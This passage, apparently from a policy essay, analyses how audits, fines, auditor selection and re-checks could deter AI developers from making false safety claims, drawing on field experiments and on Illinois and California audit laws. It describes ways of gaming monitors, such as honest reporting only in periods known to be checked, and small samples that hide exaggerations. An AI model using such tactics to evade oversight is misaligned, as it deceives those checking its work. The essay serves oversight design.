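The gain from evasion seemed to matter less. At one threshold the Danish marginal tax rate jumped from 49% to 62%, so each hidden krone above it saved more tax. Many people reported incomes right at the threshold, but according to NBER the vast majority of them weren't evading. One possible reason is that a fine based on unpaid tax grows with the gain. A fine capped at $1 million stops growing once it reaches the cap.

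### Audits that can prove something

Even when an audit is certain, most of the misconduct may continue. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java, each about to build a gravel road with public money. In 283 of them, chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that the central government would audit the project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to essentially 100%. When the roads were finished, Olken's engineers dug samples out of them, priced the materials and asked villagers what wages they had received. He then compared each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts.

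On average, 24% of the money was missing. The audits, which officials knew were coming, cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to just under 20%.

The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which weren't enough to convict anyone of theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In the notation used here, a was close to 1 but s was low, at least for criminal penalties. The main sanction was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The size of the audits' effect is therefore surprising.

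A much smaller increase in audit risk had a larger effect on corrupt purchasing in Brazil. The federal audit agency normally audited about 5% of municipalities a year, chosen by public lottery. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes an experiment in which the agency picked 120 municipalities at random in May 2009 and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later, giving each a 25% chance of being audited. The share of audited money involved in procurement corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points.

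The same increase in audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of local health services or on compliance with the rules for cash payments to poor families. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to how easily misconduct is detected and the consequences of being caught.

| Activity | Without an audit | With an audit | Effect of higher audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Officials can hide corruption | Compulsory paperwork makes it fairly easy to prove | Corruption fell |
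| Health services | Staff can hide low effort | Patients and staff give conflicting accounts | None found |
| Cash payments | Neighbours can see a family's income and number of children | Auditors learn little that is new | None found; most people already complied |

The sanctions differed too. A corrupt procurement official risked a fine and prison, while a health worker who didn't turn up risked at most losing the job. For health services, s × F was therefore so low that more audits added almost nothing to the expected penalty. For cash payments, r was already high enough to keep people honest. This explanation fits the results well, but Zamboni and Litschig couldn't test it directly because they had no data on the sanctions that followed the audits. They also had audit findings from only 30 of the municipalities that faced the higher risk.

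For each percentage point increase in audit risk, procurement corruption fell about six times as much in one study as missing money did in the Indonesian study. This ratio is crude because the two studies measure different things, but it is a reason not to apply one study's effect size to another kind of audit.

### Why more inspections barely changed pollution in Gujarat

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, required factories to install equipment that cleans their emissions. Nearly all of them installed it, but they did not always run it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test whether more inspections would help. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a random half of the 960 factories in the experiment.

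Total pollution fell only slightly. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that the improvement came mainly from factories that would otherwise have been just over the legal limit and moved just under it. The regulator found many more factories at one or two times the limit, but no additional ones at five or ten times.

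The regulator was already visiting the worst polluters. Before the experiment added random visits, half of the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits therefore went mostly to ordinary polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated, using a model fitted to the data, that an inspection the regulator chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

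Ordinary polluters also had little reason to fear inspections. The regulator could shut a factory down, at least temporarily, but it reserved such penalties for extreme violations. Microeconomic Insights concludes that an average factory wouldn't be penalized even if an inspector came every day. For that factory, s was about zero, so p was about zero at any audit rate.

The experiment tested extra inspections under a regulator that ignored most of what inspectors found, so it isn't evidence that inspections never work. In a 2012 study of dangerous industries in California, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with similar workplaces they hadn't picked. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries. Inspectors in California could fine an employer for an ordinary violation, which may be why their visits had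 more effect.

### Certainty and severity

Under Becker's argument, a regulator can trade the probability of a fine against its size. Testing this properly requires varying both, but most field studies vary only one.

The best test on firms that varies both the stated chance of an audit and the stated penalty comes from Uruguay. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), by Marcelo Bergolo and colleagues, describes letters that the tax authority sent to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters gave figures for the chance of an audit and the penalty for evasion, which varied at random from firm to firm. Firms that received these figures paid about 6% more tax than firms whose letters didn't mention audits. But firms told of a higher audit probability paid no more than those told of a lower one, and the size of the penalty made no clear difference either.

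The Uruguayan firms seem to have reacted to the reminder that audits exist and ignored the stated probabilities and penalties. A precise calculation of the expected penalty, p × F, may therefore be a poor guide to how much a policy deters. A frontier developer has many more lawyers than a small shop and would probably do the calculation. Even so, its executives may react more to a vivid case against a rival than to a figure in a statute.

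Studies of real penalties suggest that companies revise their estimate of s when a regulator proves willing to punish. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut the rate of water-pollution violations across its state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills improved nearly as much as the fined mill. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Regulators didn't hand out these fines at random, so the estimate is less secure than an experimental one, but the drop in violations is hard to explain any other way.

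Publicity can have a similar effect. Matthew Johnson studied the US workplace safety agency's policy of issuing a press release whenever a penalty passed a certain size. He compared cases just above and below the cut-off and found that nearby employers in the same industry complied much better after a press release. He estimated in 2020 that the agency would need about 210 more inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release.

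The researchers in Gujarat recommend penalties that are milder but more certain. They argue that harsh penalties may be rare because they are harsh. Becker made the same point about juries, but in Gujarat the regulator itself was reluctant to punish. Three of the researchers, with the economist Anant Sudarshan, later tested milder, more certain penalties in Surat, a large city in the same state, on 317 factories with meters that measured emissions continuously. Half of the factories stayed under the old rules. The others had to hold a permit for every unit they emitted, and the regulator deducted a charge from their deposit if they emitted more than their permits covered. These factories emitted 20% to 30% less and held enough permits 99% of the time, while the factories under the old rules met their limits only 66% of the time.

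Both groups had the meters, so better information alone can't explain the difference. Certainty may not explain all of it either, because factories in the scheme could also trade permits, which made compliance cheaper.

Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime found much stronger evidence that individuals are deterred by the certainty of being caught than by the length of a prison sentence. This finding doesn't apply directly to fines, because the tenth year of a sentence is far off when someone decides to commit a crime, while all of a $1 billion fine is due on the same day.

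Severity still matters. The sanctions for Brazilian health workers were too light for more audits to matter, and the penalties in Gujarat were heavy but almost never applied. Both cases fit p × F, because increasing one factor does little when the other is close to zero. The evidence gives much less support to Becker's further step of cutting p close to zero and relying on an enormous fine. If a legislator has to choose, a fine of $1.1 billion with yearly audits is more likely to deter the hypothetical developer than a fine of $4 billion without yearly audits, though p × F is about the same for both.

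### Lasting effects and displaced misconduct

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the same Brazilian lottery to measure whether the effect of an audit lasts. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the lottery covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some were audited more than once. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution.

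The 8% figure measures the after-effect of a past audit on officials who face the usual odds of another, so it isn't comparable with the much larger response to the 25% threat. A regulator that wants the larger effect probably has to keep the audit risk high.

Politicians may respond to audits even when their staff don't. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats after the same Brazilian audits. They found only one short-run improvement, in management practices, and only in very corrupt municipalities, even though the bureaucrats themselves faced potentially severe legal sanctions. At an AI company, a fine might similarly change the chief executive's orders without changing what the testing team does before a launch.

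Zamboni and Litschig describe other crackdowns whose effects faded. When Buenos Aires began to monitor what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by about 15%, but nine months later the reduction had shrunk to about 10%. In India, an outside group recorded whether nurses came to work, and absences fell at first. Eighteen months later the scheme had no effect, because its own administrators had undermined it.

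Misconduct can also move to areas that auditors don't check. The Indonesian officials who knew they would be audited gave more road-building jobs to their relatives, which may have replaced some of the theft. Zamboni and Litschig can't rule out that mayors shifted corruption to money that the federal agency doesn't audit, or waited until the extra scrutiny ended.

Audits can discourage good practice. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that Chilean auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable contract awarded directly, and so detected twice as many infractions. After audits, officials held fewer auctions. Developers have a similar reason to write shorter frameworks if auditors test them against every line.

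Audits may also displace monitoring by others, so a regulator can't assume that the two simply add up. In some Indonesian villages, Olken also handed out invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. These measures had little effect on average. But in *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined his experiment and found that the measures substantially reduced missing money in villages without an audit, while the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when a credible auditor is already doing it.

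The formula for p assumes that audits don't make employees less likely to report lies. If employees at the invented developer stopped reporting lies because they trusted the auditor to find them, r would fall from 0.1 to zero, and p with a yearly audit would be 15% instead of 18.5%. The required fine would rise from about $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

The comment forms reduced missing money in some cases, but only when schools distributed them, which kept the forms away from the village government. An AI developer's hotline for safety concerns probably has the same weakness if the reports go to the managers who approve releases.

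### What carries over to AI developers

These experiments average over hundreds of villages or thousands of taxpayers whose gains from cheating differ, so more auditing tends to produce a gradual improvement. A regulator of five or six frontier developers may not see a gradual improvement, and an expected effect of "8% less lying" means little for so small a group. Raising the expected penalty from $100 million to $190 million wouldn't change the invented developer's decision, but raising it by another $20 million would.

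It would also be hard to tell whether the audits had worked. Olken could dig up a road, and the Gujarat researchers could measure chimney emissions. A skipped evaluation leaves nothing outside the company to measure, so a fall in proven lies could mean either that developers had become honest or that they had become better at hiding their lies.

Random audits should be worth more for frontier developers' process claims than they were for pollution in Gujarat, provided that the regulator acts on what it finds. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat were already closely watched, and the regulator had some idea of which ones polluted most. Frontier developers are closely watched too, but journalists and watchdogs who read everything they publish still can't tell which of their process claims are false.

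The Brazilian comparison of procurement with health services probably applies best to AI safety claims. If an auditor has only interviews with the safety team, proving that a claim about an evaluation is false is like settling a dispute over a clinic's opening hours. If the law makes the developer record each step when it happens, the auditor has a paper trail to check, as in procurement. A duty to keep records would therefore raise both d and s.

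The same comparison suggests that states will gain little deterrence by adding audits without raising the fine. With a $1 million fine, yearly audits add only $135,000 to the hypothetical developer's expected penalty, which puts it in a similar position to the Brazilian health workers. Illinois will have this combination from 2028, though other laws or the risk of losing customers could make up for the weak penalty.

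Process claims today are like the self-reported income in Denmark, since nobody outside the company files a matching report. A legislature could require such reports. If a developer rents its computing, the cloud provider could tell the regulator how much the evaluation used and on which dates, and an outside testing firm could confirm that it did the work. Suppose these reports exposed 80% of false claims about evaluations. Even with no audits, p would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and a $600 million fine would mean an expected penalty of $240 million, enough to deter the lie. The same fine would deter it at any exposure rate above two thirds.

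The 80% is only an illustration, and the Danish figures don't justify expecting anything like it. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to report on it. Computing records might also show that a job ran for 20 days without showing that it was the promised evaluation.

Third parties also have to be willing to tell the truth. A Danish employer gains little by misreporting one clerk's wages, but a cloud provider may earn billions of dollars a year from a single AI developer. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

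## Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor has to see the evidence, understand it and report it to expose a lie. The catch rate, d, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. Suppose the invented developer's auditor has an 80% chance of seeing the records that reveal the lie, a 75% chance of realizing what they mean, and a 50% chance of saying so in the report. Then d is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.3, the value used so far for a yearly audit.

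Access depends on the law and the contract, and skill depends on a small pool of specialists that will take years to grow. Willingness to report bad news depends mainly on who chooses and pays the auditor, and a legislature can change that with a few sentences of law. If the auditor reported 95% of the lies it recognized, d would rise to 0.57 and p would rise from 18.5% to about 31%. The expected penalty from a $600 million fine would then be $184 million, just short of the $200 million gain. Raising access from 80% to 90% as well would bring d to 0.64, slightly above the 0.63 needed to deter lying with this fine.

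### Why an auditor may prefer to find nothing

A developer that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the work for five more years if the relationship stays friendly. Reporting a false safety claim would then cost the auditor $5 million. Even without a bribe, the auditor has a reason to accept the safety team's summary and never ask for the computing logs, and it can do this without writing anything untrue.

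Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

An auditor's temptation to favor a client grows with the business it could lose. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared two credit-rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business to lose.

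Reputation should discourage leniency, because an audit is worth little to a developer if nobody trusts the auditor. But customers and insurers can avoid a lenient auditor only if they find out what it missed, and most lies stay hidden. In Gujarat, many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because, they said, they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

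### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the state's environmental audits in 1996 because inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, took readings and sent a report to the regulator. Audit teams needed engineering and science degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

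The low price of audits suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a shorter report on the same experiment, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some said they could buy one for 10,000. Most of the factories were textile plants, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

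The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. They made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $950), enough for a thorough audit and a modest profit.
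3. Independent technical teams, mostly from engineering colleges, returned unannounced to a random 20% of the audited sites and repeated the readings. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which sites would get one.
4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

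Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing* quotes Greenstone's summary that auditors under the old system found 7% of factories over the limit for particulates, an especially harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they reported only about one in eight. The auditors had the equipment and training, so most of the failure must have come from not taking measurements or not reporting what they found.

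Average pollution at the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at those with the highest readings, which the regulator also punished most harshly. Doubling the state's own inspections had barely reduced pollution. Better audits seem to have reduced it more, though only because the regulator sometimes acted on what the auditors found.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four. Accuracy pay began a year after the other three, and they have some non-experimental evidence that it improved reporting further.

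The parts of this design probably depend on one another. Random assignment and central payment stop a factory from punishing an honest auditor, but an auditor on a flat fee could still invent the numbers without visiting the factory. The re-checks make that risky, and generous pay gives the auditor more to lose. Duflo and colleagues point to a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A legislature that copied only the random assignment would be trying something the experiment didn't test.

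AI audits are harder to re-check than pollution audits. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney, typically six days after the first visit. When an AI developer has skipped an evaluation, the second auditor has to rely on the developer's records, as the first one did. Better incentives also can't make up for auditors' lack of access or skill, which was much less of a problem in Gujarat.

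The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a state would pay for one. It does show that some companies will avoid audits altogether. Around 30% of factories under each system filed no audit report in a given year, and many of those went unpunished.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, each large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days. The audit covers all of section 10, including the duty to follow the frontier AI framework and the ban on false statements. An auditor who finds that the hypothetical developer skipped its evaluation must therefore also consider whether its announcement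 was false.

The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor who reported something awkward. The act doesn't specify whether selling other services to the developer counts as a financial interest. It also sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client, although even Gujarat's old system had one.

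The access rules are better. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Though these restrictions make sense for details about biological weapons, they would leave the auditor with little to show a prosecutor or a second auditor if someone later questioned the findings.

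The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and list the information they reviewed. A lead auditor signs the report. The list of information reviewed may be the most useful part, because it shows whether the auditor looked at computing logs or only at slides.

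The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, much as in California. If the Attorney General asks for the report, the act again provides for a redacted copy. Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to hold some. A court could presumably order a developer to hand over an unredacted report, but the Attorney General would first need a reason to ask for it.

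The act penalizes only the developer, so an auditor who overlooks a lie or decides not to mention it faces no penalty. A developer that refuses to hire an auditor faces the same low cap on penalties as one that lies, so in the running example a first refusal would cost at most $1 million and save the $5 million cost of an audit. But everyone would notice the refusal, and a company with business customers would find it hard to explain.

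Law firms are already advising developers on how to prepare for audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) recommends identifying possible auditors before 2028, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests a trial audit. A trial can help an honest developer fix mistakes early, but it also lets a dishonest one find out how thorough an auditor is before hiring it for the audit that the public will see.

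The requirement might not survive until 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, thinks it may make Illinois more vulnerable to a federal challenge than other states, though it considers one far from certain. The act lets a developer follow a federal regime instead, but only one with equivalent independent audits.

### California's auditors

California now has laws about AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to use one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to take steps to select and regulate independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

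The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a voluntary framework. An early version would have rewarded developers for taking part. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed amendments in August clarifying that a developer didn't have to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California.

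Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because the presumption would have given developers another reason to look for a lenient certifier. But if the law neither requires nor rewards an audit, the developers who buy one will mostly be those with little to hide, and the developer in the invented example would not be among them.

On November 18 Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four expert advisers to the state, who want to go further. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The panel suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers, as the Gujarat researchers did.

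As of December 2026, none of this is law. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405, but compulsory audits, licences and official assignment would need new legislation, which can't be introduced before December 7. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention auditors.

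| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a bad auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Decertification, on paper |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Lower pay after a re-check, and decertification |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nothing under the act |
| California, current law | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Depends on rules that the state is still writing |
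| California, November proposals | Possibly state officials | The developer | Loss of its licence |

One argument for letting developers choose their auditor is that they know which auditors understand their systems. They also have good reason to be careful about who sees their model weights, and if officials chose instead, they might steer work to their favourites. A random draw among licensed auditors would prevent favouritism, and the developer could reject an auditor on stated security grounds. There may be only three or four competent auditors, so the draw would not be very random, but the developer would still lose the power to dismiss an auditor for being thorough.

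Having the state pay the auditor should be the easier change. Illinois already charges each large frontier developer its share of the cost of administering the act. It could add audit fees to that charge and pay the auditors itself.

### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

Developers have also promised outside scrutiny that no law requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

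An embedded evaluator should have much better access than an auditor who arrives months later. Someone working in the building could see whether a 20-day evaluation was running on day three, and the invented developer would need that person to stay quiet as well as its own staff. But people who share an office for a year tend to become friends, and an evaluator who depends on the company's invitation faces the soft pressure that Saurous described. An external auditor keeps more distance but sees less. The two would work well together if different organizations supplied them and neither needed the developer's permission to publish.

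These promises would become legally binding if a developer wrote them into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53. A regulator could therefore ask each company that has promised outside scrutiny why the promise isn't in its framework.

### Gaming an honest auditor

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can fail if the developer knows when it will check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 periods to an auditor who checks only some of them. A company that knows the schedule can report honestly in the periods that will be checked and exaggerate in the others, so the auditor sees a perfect record. Auditing more often after a suspicious result doesn't help, because no result looks suspicious. The auditor no longer sees a perfect record if it picks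 the periods at random and keeps them secret.

A developer can also hide an exaggeration by reporting on fewer cases. Suppose it says that its staff reviewed 45% of the conversations flagged as dangerous, when the true share is 40%. If the claim rests on 1,000 conversations, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the 5-point exaggeration exceeds it. With 100 conversations, the margin is nearly 10 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Burnat and Davidson propose a minimum sample size, with an automatic flag for any report that falls below it.

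These simulations use invented parameters, so they don't show how often companies do such things, but they add to the case for picking claims at random and in secret. Changing auditors every few years also makes it harder for developers to learn an auditor's habits, though each new auditor will need time to understand the developer's systems.

### Checking the auditor's work

An auditor deciding whether to keep quiet faces the same calculation as a developer deciding whether to lie. Keeping quiet is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the chance of punishment times the penalty. Gujarat's old system had a severe penalty, decertification, but hardly anyone re-checked the readings, so the expected penalty was close to zero. Licensing in California would have the same weakness if nobody repeated any of the auditors' work.

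The auditor would lose $5 million by reporting the hypothetical developer's lie. If the regulator sends a second team to re-check a random 10% of audits, and that team proves the auditor's failure to report 80% of the time, an auditor that stays silent has an 8% chance of being punished. To deter it, the penalty must be at least $5 million / 0.08, or $62.5 million.

| Share of audits re-checked | Penalty needed |
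|---|---|
| 5% | $125 million |
| 10% | $62.5 million |
| 20% (as in Gujarat) | $31 million |
| 25% | $25 million |

Few AI auditors could pay $62.5 million, but the regulator can revoke any auditor's licence. If the auditor has five clients like this one, losing its licence would cost it five years of profit from each, or $25 million in total. That loss alone is enough to deter the auditor if the regulator re-checks a quarter of audits.

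With only five or six frontier developers, re-checking 10% of audits would mean about one re-check every two years, and an auditor might reasonably expect to avoid one. It would be better to re-check a random fifth of the claims in every audit. Each claim would be as likely to be re-checked as if the regulator re-checked 20% of whole audits, but a second team would visit every year. The regulator could also use the results to measure the catch rate instead of relying on the guess of 0.3.

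Re-checks can deter an auditor from giving in to soft pressure, but not from taking a large bribe. If the auditor reports the lie, the hypothetical developer faces a 50% chance of a $600 million fine, or $300 million on average. If the auditor keeps quiet and a re-check has an 8% chance of exposing the lie, the average falls to about $52 million. The auditor's silence is therefore worth almost $250 million to the developer. A penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to make the auditor refuse that much, so a regulator has to block the payment instead. Bribery is already a crime, so the developer is more likely to pay the auditor legally, such as through a generous consulting contract a year later. Banning other business between the two for several years would prevent most such payments. Agarwal and colleagues recall an older remedy from Becker and the economist George Stigler, who suggested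 paying enforcers so well that collusion isn't worth the risk.

How a government pays auditors also affects how hard they look. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators and the government pays those regulators. If the government pays only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave well around the most capable regulators, which then catch nothing and earn nothing, so investing in better detection stops being worthwhile. They recommend paying every private regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. Their model simplifies by assuming that companies and regulators copy whatever strategies have been earning the most, but the recommended flat fee with re-checks is close to what worked in Gujarat.

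The rule has to define which lies an auditor "should have caught". A second team with more time will sometimes find a lie that a careful auditor missed. If auditors can lose their licences for that, they will avoid the most complicated developers or charge very high fees. The rule could punish an auditor only if the evidence was in records it had reviewed, or if it skipped a step that the audit standard required. An auditor that never asked for the computing logs would then be at fault if the standard required it to.

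## Side effects of heavier penalties and how to limit them

A developer facing a heavy fine for false claims can promise less, describe its work more vaguely or spend money to hide what it did, instead of running the test it promised. Honest developers also react to the fine, because a court might punish them by mistake. A regulator can limit these effects, but most of the remedies have drawbacks.

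### Weaker promises

Heavier fines for lying can encourage developers to promise less. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework says. If the hypothetical developer replaced its 20-day evaluation with a two-day one, it could release 18 days earlier and earn $180 million without saying anything false. That is 90% of what it would have earned by lying. California's current fine is too small to have this effect. The expected penalty is only $50,000, so a cynical developer would earn more by promising the 20-day evaluation and not completing it.

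In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety framework. The old version implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the new version drops this commitment and turns protection of model weights against state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes from "hard commitments".

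Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the later safeguards might be impossible for one company acting alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Legal penalties are not among these reasons, and the timing doesn't suggest that they were a motive. Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. Anthropic also doesn't use the RSP to comply with the act. It uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it outlined in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) notes that no other major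 AI company had yet detailed such a plan.

The law may have had more to do with Anthropic's decision to keep two documents. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the RSP as an example of the practices the act would formalize. A company worried about fines would have a reason to separate its ambitious promises from its enforceable ones. But Anthropic says the RSP should reflect what it considers best practice even where that differs from legal requirements, and nothing public shows a legal motive. Even with separate documents, a lie about following the RSP could still be illegal, because SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

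Critics were angrier about the broken expectation than about the new text. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that "at any time" is unfair because the change took a long and laborious process. Both have a point, since the process slowed the revision but gave outsiders no power to stop it.

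Karnofsky also describes how an ambitious promise can encourage false claims. Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He was defending his own revision of the policy, but this is awkward for an insider to admit, which makes it more believable.

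A stricter promise raises G, the developer's gain from secretly breaking it. If the hypothetical developer had promised a 90-day pause instead of a 20-day evaluation, it would gain $900 million by secretly breaking the promise. With p at 18.5%, the fine needed to deter that lie would be about $4.9 billion instead of $1.08 billion. If a legislature can't pass a fine that large, it may get more honest claims when developers make less demanding promises.

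A regulator can check whether companies are weakening their commitments by comparing versions of each framework and counting the commitments that contain a number, a date or a named test. It needs to start counting before it raises the fine. Zhu compared framework versions and found plenty of weakening while American fines were tiny or absent, so without a baseline, a later count would show little about the effect of a higher fine. Frequent revisions add to the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between April and July alone. Anthropic offers a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for several versions, but not for the February version, which was the largest rewrite. A law could require a redline for every revision at almost no cost.

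The law could remedy this by setting minimum commitments, such as an evaluation of a certain length, but legislators may choose a test that soon becomes useless. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. Slower laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have come out. A law that named the best tests of 2024 would have required developers to keep running them.

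Requiring advance notice is more flexible. SB 53 allows a weaker commitment to take effect up to 30 days before it is published. If it instead took effect 30 days after publication, the hypothetical developer would have to hold its finished model for 30 days, at a cost of $300 million, to avoid a $200 million evaluation, so it would run the evaluation. The rule wouldn't protect later models, and it would delay some sensible changes, because a developer replacing a bad test with a good one might have to wait while the regulator decided whether the change weakened the commitment.

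Developers can also leave a promise in place but narrow what it covers. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of their examples, when the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the legal definition. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet documented much avoision of the EU's AI Act, so the tactics they list are mostly predictions.

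SB 53 has a loophole of this kind. A developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer that set a high threshold could release a much more capable model as a minor update. The legislature could define the term by an outside measure, such as the amount of computing used since the last assessment, but developers would then design their updates to stay just below that threshold.

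### Vague wording and redactions

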